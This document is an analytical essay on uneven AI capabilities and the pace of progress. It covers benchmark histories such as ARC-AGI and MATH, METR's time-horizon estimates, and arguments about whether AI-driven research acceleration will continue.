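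The index also depends heavily on which humans the models are compared with. The math figures compare Gemini with experts. Against average adults, both versions would probably reach the limit of 3, which would raise the index to about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

The limit can also hide jaggedness. Suppose a future model scores 5 standard deviations above the human average on one task and 12 above on another. With $C$ at 3, both scores count as 3 and the index is zero. As models pass the best humans on more tasks, the index will tend to fall even if their skills remain very uneven.

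The lowest value in the profile is more useful for finding a lower bound than the average or the index. A model that is equally bad at everything has an index of zero. Gemini's lowest value rose from −1.02 to 0.47, so the newer version was above the human average on both tasks. A business would want to know the lowest value across the tasks its own work requires.

### Skills that are easy to practice

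Jaggedness arises partly because some tasks are much easier to train on than others. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a cheap and reliable way to recognize success. A computer can run a program against tests or check a proof written in Lean, a language for stating mathematics precisely, so a developer can run millions of attempts without paying anyone to grade them. Writing a marketing plan is harder to train on because no computer can reliably check whether the plan is wise.

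Even with an automatic check, a skill may not carry over if the practice setting differs from the real one. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) borrows a robotics term for this in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*: the sim-to-real gap, or the difference between a simulation and the world it imitates. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and it then walked in the real world without any adjustments. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way. A floor stays the same whatever the robot does, but a simulation of hammering has to get all the forces between hand and hammer right, and a small error can leave the robot with a grip that fails with a real hammer.

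Lee argues that programming and mathematics are more like walking. A programming language follows exactly the same rules in training as at work, and mathematicians are likely to accept a proof that passes in Lean. But most office jobs involve other people, whose reactions are almost impossible to simulate. A salesperson's pitch changes what the customer does next, and an AI developer can't replay the same customer a million times. Lee therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028, though many people expect it to.

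This explains the pattern of recent progress well, but the forecast is less certain. Developers can also learn from real use or pay professionals for examples of their work. Both are slower and more expensive than simulation. That supports Lee's view that progress will be slower in these jobs, but it doesn't show how much slower.

### Gaps in the training data

A model can also fail an easy task because its training data contained almost no examples of it. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia trained a small language model on a million solutions to randomly arranged puzzles. The model then solved 99.9% of new random puzzles. It could not have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

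Bhatia then gave the model a puzzle that was one move from solved. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It failed the same way on a puzzle that was already solved, and assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Random arrangements are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a set of a million training puzzles would probably contain none that close. This model was therefore trained almost entirely on hard cases, whereas a person learns the easy ones first and works up to the hard ones.

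The model is tiny and was trained only on this puzzle, whereas frontier models train on a vast range of text and probably have fewer gaps this stark. But the experiment shows that success on a hard version of a task doesn't guarantee success on an easy one, even when the rules are identical. A developer who knew about the gap could presumably fix it by adding easy puzzles to the training data, but with a frontier model it is hard to know which easy cases are missing.

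### One weak step in a long job

Uneven ability matters more for whole jobs than for separate tasks. If a model completes the three independent steps of a job 99%, 99% and 20% of the time, it finishes the whole job about 20% of the time. Perfecting the two strong steps would barely change that, but raising the weak one to 90% would bring the success rate to 88%.

Mollick, who helped coin the term "jagged frontier", gives a medical example in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing). Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The model screened more than 146,000 citations and finished in two days work that would normally take about twelve years. It was more accurate than human reviewers overall, but it could not open supplementary files or email a study's authors for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than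 1% of the errors, but they meant a person still had to be involved.

Limits like these can make a model look further from doing a job than it is. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system. For example, models could write good book summaries long before they could turn them into attractive slides, because they had to build the slides with code. When Google released a much better image generator, its software could draw each slide as a picture, and performance on the whole task improved at once.

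Improving one weak step can take a job from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, while average benchmark scores hardly move. But some weak steps don't depend on the model. A clinical trial of a new drug needs patients and time, however quickly AI finds the drug.

### Will the unevenness shrink?

The writer Tomas Pueyo argues that jaggedness will matter less and less because human ability is mostly fixed while AI ability is growing fast. On his view, a model's weakest skills will also improve, and they could overtake the best human even if its strongest skills improve faster and stay far ahead.

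Some well-known weaknesses have disappeared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Language models struggled with basic arithmetic four years ago and now prove major theorems.

These are also the weaknesses that attracted the most attention. A famous benchmark with low scores gives every developer a target, so success on it is weaker evidence about skills nobody measures. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they could not have trained for, to see whether scores rise with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

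Mollick expects jaggedness to last, mainly because models do not permanently learn from new tasks as people do. A model that does not learn this way could be superhuman at many things and still be unable to do jobs that depend on experience. In July 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that models still struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. Morris and colleagues also think jaggedness will probably last, but say a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever it lacked.

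Pueyo is probably right about skills that developers can measure and have a reason to improve. There is less reason to expect the same of other skills, because not every skill has reliably improved as general capability has grown. Epoch AI sees no obvious limit in principle to training models on everything, but if skills are mostly separate, developers have to pay to improve each one. A fall in investment would then slow progress unevenly, and skills that few customers pay for would probably stall first.

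## Which tasks have stayed hard, and how long do such tasks last?

If the skills that few customers pay for stall first, models should mostly still fail at tasks that developers have neglected. Some failures in late 2026 fit that description, such as misreading the time on a clock face. But models also still fail to plan research or finish a long office job without help, and developers badly want them to do both.

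### Designing evaluations

Most of METR's older tasks have results that a computer can check. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added some that depend on judgment. In one, models design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then score. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to the same article. This is hard to reconcile with the first finding, unless models can meet METR's bar without producing useful designs. But the change in rating suggests progress that a count of useful designs would miss.

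*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* explains how this can happen. When people simply accept or reject a model's research ideas, each generation of models can come closer to the standard and still have every idea rejected. Suppose the quality of a model's designs follows a bell curve, and the average for the first generation is four standard deviations below the bar. Each later generation moves one standard deviation closer:

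| Generation | Average distance below the bar | Share of designs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 standard deviations | 1 in 31,000 |
| Second | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| Third | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 in 6 |

A reviewer who reads twenty designs from each generation will probably find no acceptable ones in the first three generations and about three in the fourth. The models improve by the same amount each time, but the reviewer sees no progress for three generations and then a jump.

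### Grading philosophical arguments

Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another of METR's new tasks. The task probably uses LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset that METR (2026) had already used in September to test Opus 5.5.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes LMCA, a dataset built for questions that have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, such as whether people have free will. Experts can often agree on whether an objection to an argument is good even when they cannot mark a conclusion as correct, so each item pairs a short argument with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1, and a model's score depends on how closely its ratings match theirs.

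One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a poor objection, because the premise only describes what somebody believes. A better critique is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the poor critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

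Models have improved at ranking critiques of arguments. Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model ranked two critiques of the same argument in the wrong order, counting large mistakes more heavily. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 had 0.146, and GPT-5 from August 2025 had 0.080. GPT-4o's error was thus about 16% lower than that of random ratings, and GPT-5's was about 54% lower.

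Epoch AI now reports results on a larger version of LMCA, scoring each model by the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The dataset's creators estimate that the highest achievable score is about 85, because the experts disagree with each other. A model could score well partly by recognizing whether a researcher or a model wrote each critique, since most of the critiques written by models are weak and most of the long ones written by the researchers are strong.

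### Lapses of taste

Mollick found that Claude Fable 5.2's weaknesses had become harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or invented facts. In one test, Mollick asked it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before the projects go out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the service's first issues.

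Mollick, who evaluates business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get this business plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. Fable estimated that the plan had a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick stopped the test before the service could take customers' money, so the test provides evidence that Fable can plan a business, but little about whether it can run one.

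Other AI systems and Mollick's own checks found no major factual errors in Fable's course on W. H. Auden's reading list, but the first version was joyless and the second childish. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, Fable wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable had used other AI agents to critique every word, but they evidently missed these problems.

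This is one person's judgment of one project, and no human team worked on the same request for comparison. A human designer might also have needed two rounds of criticism, but a good one would probably have noticed that the first version was no fun.

### Long jobs, clock faces and robots

More than 300 experts in 55 fields helped to build Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The results of these tasks can be verified, unlike those of METR's judgment tasks. In June 2026, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* reported that frontier models fully completed, on average, less than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier.

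Scores on the benchmark as a whole are much higher. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* lists OpenAI's own results of 52.7% for GPT-5.6 in July and 60.0% for GPT-6.1 Terra in October. These figures include easier tasks, so they don't show whether scores on the hardest tier have changed. The June figure is an average over many models and setups, and the best of them may have scored higher.

The Remote Labor Index shows a clearer trend. It consists of projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, and people judge whether a client would accept the AI's version. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. A year later, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%. The top success rate has risen about eightfold, but the best agent still fails about four projects in five.

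Reading analogue clocks is a much smaller task. On ClockBench, which Alek Safar released in September 2025, people read 89% of the clocks correctly and the best model read 13%. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best model at about 50% that spring. Newer models have probably improved further, so the task may soon be solved.

Language models can also control a simulated robot, though unreliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave them a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate on those tasks could be from about 51% to 71%.

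### A mathematics test that lasted three and a half years

People once described several other tasks as lasting obstacles. In March 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model solved about 7%. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics solved 40% of a sample, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that if trends continued, making models larger would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning.

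Later that year, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of progress on MATH. The forecasters expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022, but a Google model reached 50% that month. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 scored about 95% on a sample of the problems.

The warning was partly right. Larger models helped, but much of the improvement came from having models write out their reasoning and training them to do it well. As a forecast of slow progress, the warning would have been badly wrong.

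The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is stronger evidence of mathematical ability than a perfect score on the MATH benchmark would be, because the problem's difficulty did not depend on what AI models were bad at.

### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC test in November 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorized answers help little.

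For nearly five years, making models larger barely raised scores. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 76% within the contest's cost limit and 88% with far more computing power.

The puzzles stayed hard until developers changed their methods. OpenAI's o3 did better because it reasoned at length before answering. Models that do not reason this way still did poorly on the same puzzles in March 2026, although they had become far better at other things.

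ARC Prize announced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grid puzzle, but the solver has to combine several rules or apply them differently depending on context. Reasoning models scored in the single digits at first. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85%.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the grids with interactive games, in which a player has to explore, guess the goal and plan a route to it. People can solve all the games. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

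By late July, a system called Tycho had solved all the public demonstration games for $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. This result was weaker evidence than a score on the hidden games, since anyone can study the public ones in advance. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on hidden games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

That score depended on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard setup, which is the same for every company, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored at most 62.7% in this setup, and 17.5% at a low reasoning effort setting. With OpenAI's software, which used the same two memory settings that had helped GPT-5.6, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level. Astra could evidently work out the games, but in the standard setup it often lost track of what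 it had learned.

The result also contradicted ARC Prize's prediction that AI would need many more moves than people even when it won. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public to measure the difference. In a run with OpenAI's software, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but does not consider Astra a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

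Counting a benchmark as nearly solved once a model reaches 85%, these barriers lasted as follows:

| Benchmark | Published | Early score | First score of 85% or more | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% | 88%, December 2024 | 5 years |
| MATH | March 2021 | 7% | 95%, September 2024 | 3.5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Single digits | 85%, February 2026 | 11 months |
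| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | 99.9%, by September 2026 | 5 months |

The table includes only solved benchmarks, so one published in March 2026 could be in it by December only if it was solved in less than nine months. The table therefore can't establish that benchmarks are now solved ten times faster than they used to be. The Remote Labor Index, which is older than ARC-AGI-3, has already gone unsolved for longer than ARC-AGI-2 did and is still at about 21%. A fair estimate would count how many of the benchmarks published in a given year, including those still unsolved, were solved within a fixed time. ARC-AGI-3 also would not yet count as solved under ARC Prize's standard setup.

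### Why new benchmarks start with low scores

Researchers build new benchmarks mostly from tasks that current models fail, because the old benchmarks run out of hard items. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing more than 80% of METR's time-horizon tasks, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). The model's estimated time horizon was 12 hours, but the 95% range extended to 60 hours.

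Cooper and colleagues selected for difficulty even more directly. To make the dataset hard for the best models, they had models write many critiques and then added ones that their best AI judges disagreed on.

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 tasks, of which the best current model solves 700, and publishes the 300 failures as a new benchmark. That model's score on the benchmark is zero. The next model solves the same 700 tasks and 60 of the 300 failures. This improvement raises the best score from 0% to 20% on the new benchmark, but only from 70% to 76% on the original 1,000 tasks.

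Chance can exaggerate the jump. If 100 of those 300 failures were on tasks that the old model solves half the time, running it again would produce about 50 successes, so it would score 17% without having improved.

A low first score is therefore weak evidence of how long a benchmark will last. The best early score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%, about six times as high as GPT-5.5's score on ARC-AGI-3, yet ARC-AGI-3 was solved first. Scores from the next two or three generations of models are better evidence, if the benchmark gives credit for partial progress.

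### What the lasting cases have in common

Several of the hard cases have slow or unclear feedback, which makes reinforcement learning difficult. For example, it would take a year to find out whether Fable's business earns $20,000. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found the expected pattern inside AI companies. Where results were easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary.

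The pattern has continued in newer models. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and misjudged which information mattered. METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, though it based this partly on information from Anthropic.

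Cooper and colleagues have more direct evidence. They found that reasoning at length, which had helped models solve the first ARC test, made little difference to how well models graded arguments. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it does not carry over to grading arguments. Those comparisons date from 2025, so newer models may benefit more.

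How hard a question is for people seems to matter less than whether there is an accepted method for settling it. Cooper and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a question LMCA leaves out because it has such a method. Fourteen months later the hypothesis had a proof, but METR still found models worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

But some tasks with clear feedback have also stayed hard, so there must be other causes. A program can draw a million clock faces and label each with the right time, yet models were terrible at reading them in 2025, most likely because few developers had tried to fix the problem. Agents' Last Exam also has verifiable results, and its hardest tier probably stayed hard because the jobs are long and one mistake can ruin the result. A simulated robot gives quick feedback too, but controlling a body is very different from the text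 and code on which language models mostly train.

Some tasks without an answer key are counterexamples in the other direction: models have improved at grading philosophical arguments, and Fable wrote a plausible business plan. Feedback can also become clearer when somebody pays for it. LMCA now contains 2,140 expert ratings. In August, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined it with two other benchmarks in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, because they want AI to help manage AI's risks, and the answers in much of that work can't practically be tested. A developer could use ratings like these for training as well as testing.

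Unclear feedback is a reason to expect slower progress, rather than none. A weakness that persists only because nobody has worked on it could disappear in one release. Weaknesses are most likely to last when developers have tried hard to fix them, each attempt takes months to judge, and scores have improved little over several generations of models. Difficulty running a real business may be one such weakness, but nobody has tested it enough to know.

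### Planning around a particular task

Broad progress does not guarantee success on a particular unsolved task. In the year that models went from failing almost all of ARC-AGI-3 to solving it, they also improved greatly at freelance projects but still failed most of them. A design agency would have done better to follow results on complete design projects, and keep its designers until those results were good, than to assume it could hand over whole projects by the end of 2026 because models were "getting better at everything".

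A model's failure today does not guarantee that the next model will fail. In the spring of 2026, a website could have kept out automated visitors by asking them to solve an unfamiliar puzzle game, because the best models failed almost all such games. By September, that defense could have stopped working against anyone with access to the best model and enough money to run it. Astra's run through the hidden games cost $19,000, so the expense might have protected the website a little longer.

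## Can the recent pace of progress be taken as a minimum?

The owner of that website needed to know how soon models would be able to play unfamiliar games. The field claim covers only what some model can already do, so it could not have helped. Estimating a date requires the pace claim, that future gains will come at least as fast as recent ones. The pace claim needs much stronger support than the field claim.

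### What has to keep growing

A company can keep an ability by storing the model file and paying for the chips to run it, but to keep up a pace of progress it has to find new gains every year. Forecasters often measure those gains as growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a better method trains an equally good model with half the computing power, effective compute doubles on the same chips.

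Suppose training compute and efficiency each double once a year, so effective compute doubles twice a year. If a developer stops adding chips but keeps improving its methods at the same rate, effective compute doubles only once a year, so the pace halves even though no model has lost any ability.

A steady budget doesn't guarantee a steady pace either, because the recent pace has depended on companies that kept growing. A developer that doubles the size of its training runs every year needs twice as much computing power each year, from more or better chips. Researchers also use up the easy ideas first, so each further gain in efficiency tends to take more work.

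### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November.

These figures cover different periods and different tasks, so they can't be read directly as a steady acceleration. On METR's original 170 tasks, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019 and 165 days since 2023. METR then added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the doubling time since 2023 fell to 131 days for mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon by as much as 57%, depending on the version, and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. So about half of the drop from 196 days to 131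 came from looking at a more recent period, and the other half from changing the tasks.

The further drop to 3.6 months is also ambiguous. METR's January release included a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months, for models since 2024. Compared with that figure, growth in 2026 might even have slowed a little.

There is better evidence that growth sped up between 2023 and 2025. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, using four measures of capability. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

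Part of the growth in horizons since 2023 may have taken little improvement in ability. GPT-4 started that period with a horizon of under four minutes, near the bottom of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where a small gain in ability can multiply the horizon several times. But growth stayed fast beyond that stretch. On METR's January tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, though the estimate comes from only two models.

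Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least certain. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The November update added much longer tasks, and Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

METR projects an exponential trend because, in the data up to March 2025, it fit far better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates toward infinity. An S-shaped curve that levels off would look almost the same in its early part, so the good fit so far can't show how long the trend will last. METR has seen no sign of slowing, and notes that small differences in the early data would give very different estimates of where an S-shaped curve levels off.

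### One year from a 16-hour horizon

Take a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's older tasks could measure reliably. If the best horizon doubles every $d$ months, then after $m$ months it is

$$h(m) = 16 \times 2^{m/d} \text{ hours}.$$

| Assumption | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Field claim only | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 53 hours | 172 hours |
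| Doubling every 4.3 months | 111 hours | 766 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 161 hours | 1,625 hours |

After one year, the horizon would be a little more than one 40-hour work week if it doubles every 7 months, and four work weeks if it doubles every 3.6 months. A two-week project that a manager wants to hand over next year would therefore fall within the horizon on the faster trend but not on the slower one. The field claim implies only that some model will still have a horizon of at least 16 hours.

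The starting point is uncertain too. The measured time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, and ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

With a 3.6-month doubling time, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting horizon would put the one-year figure between 70 and 370 hours. A 10% error in the doubling time, more than any of ErnestScribbler's variants produced, would put it between about 131 and 208 hours. The error in the starting horizon would only shift the schedule by about four months in either direction, while the effect of the doubling-time error would grow every year and be about as large after four years.

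ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias in the doubling time. METR may have had stronger experts attempt the harder tasks. If so, a task that METR lists at eight hours might take a typical expert twelve, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has also looked for acceleration inside a single company, Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

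Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. That might mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

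METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. The public figures support some acceleration at Anthropic, but the claim that AI caused most of it depends heavily on METR's judgment.

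Whether the recent pace can be taken as a minimum depends partly on whether the faster gains came from a single jump or a lasting change. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year. A one-time jump of 14 points would nearly double that year's gain, but the next year's gain would be 15 again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos class, but the unreleased models make that much harder to believe.

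The recent speed-up could still be a mixture of a one-time jump and faster growth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the data quite well. If that is right, projecting the full 1.9-fold speed-up into next year would wrongly assume that part of a one-time gain will repeat.

### Cotra's argument for further acceleration

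In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast, and that the effect could compound. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

The argument starts from effective compute. Let $c$ be the growth rate that comes from more training computing and $a$ the rate that comes from better methods. If $c$ stays the same and the total doubles, the new rate for methods, $a'$, has to satisfy

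$$c + a' = 2(c + a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{a'}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}.$$

Methods must now improve three times as fast if they used to contribute as much as computing, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to contribute twice as much. Cotra settles on a factor of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor $L$ and experiment computing $K$ matter equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to $\sqrt{LK}$. With the same chips, improving methods twice as fast takes four times as much labor, and three times as fast takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate of the labor needed to ten times as much. Each researcher would then do ten days of work per calendar day.

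Anthropic's staff report a similar speed-up, about twelvefold, from the company's internal models. Such reports are weak evidence, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In July, Kwa (2026), also at METR, instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

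The last step in Cotra's argument is that better AI speeds up researchers, who then build better AI sooner. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on the starting estimate. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 replaces 2, and computing and methods contribute equally, methods would need to improve 1.8 times as fast. That would take only about 3.2 times as much labor, not counting any extra needed because new ideas get harder to find.

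By the same formula, reaching four times the old pace would require methods to improve seven times as fast, which takes 49 times the original labor, compared with nine times for the first doubling. The pace would therefore double again only if AI made researchers more than five times as fast as they already are with its help. Whether AI will improve enough to do that is the main uncertainty in the argument. If it doesn't, Anthropic could still keep its present pace for a while, but even that would require AI's help to keep growing, because the research keeps getting harder.

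The group behind the AI 2027 scenario thinks further acceleration is likely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Most of their simple methods extrapolate a recent trend with no extra acceleration, and these give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. METR's assessment was their biggest reason for changing their forecast, so their agreement with Cotra is not independent evidence.

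### Why the pace could fall

Reinforcement learning may have given developers a few years of cheap gains that they can't repeat. If it takes up 1% of a training budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by only 9%. Once it takes up half the budget, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. If those gains explained all of the recent speedup, the doubling time should eventually drift back toward seven months, but METR's November figure doesn't show this.

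The gains may also stay concentrated where results are easy to check. If AI research increasingly depends on choices that take a long time to confirm, such as which research direction to pursue, progress could slow even while models keep getting better at writing code.

Experiments might limit progress more than Cotra's formula suggests, because in the formula, enough extra labor can make up for any shortage of chips. Suppose instead that testing an idea takes a week on a thousand chips, and a company has enough chips to run ten tests at a time. Researchers who think ten times as fast can choose better ideas to test, but they still get only ten results a week.

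In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against a tight limit, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Buying more chips would help if manufacturers could supply them, but memory is already scarce. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. AI companies can outbid phone makers for part of the rest, but that capacity is limited, so growth at the same rate will eventually require new factories, which take years to build.

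Companies also need money to pay for all this, and investors became more nervous in the fall of 2026. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record. Later that month, Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. If lenders lend less, companies that rely on borrowing will have to order fewer chips.

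Revenue growth is evidence to the contrary. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Companies can spend that money on computing whatever happens to their share prices. Anthropic also went public that fall, in a stock sale that Newsroom America calls a "blockbuster".

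A fall in share prices therefore makes a slowdown more likely but doesn't show that one has begun. It would also take time to affect models, since companies train this year's models on chips they ordered earlier. Suppose, following Cotra's accounting, that computing and methods each used to add one unit of growth a year, and that methods now add three. If the computing used for training stopped growing, the total would drop from four units to three, still 1.5 times the old pace of two. That assumes researchers keep enough chips for their experiments, and a funding crisis could also leave them without enough.

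### The record of earlier forecasts

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. Participants in Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 forecasting project, who greatly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, also underestimated it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They expected a top score of about 57% by June 2022, but the best model reached about 68%. Even in that year of surprisingly fast progress, they were slightly too optimistic about another of the project's four benchmarks, which tests whether image classifiers can resist deliberate tampering with pictures. They expected about 70%, and the best result was about 67%.

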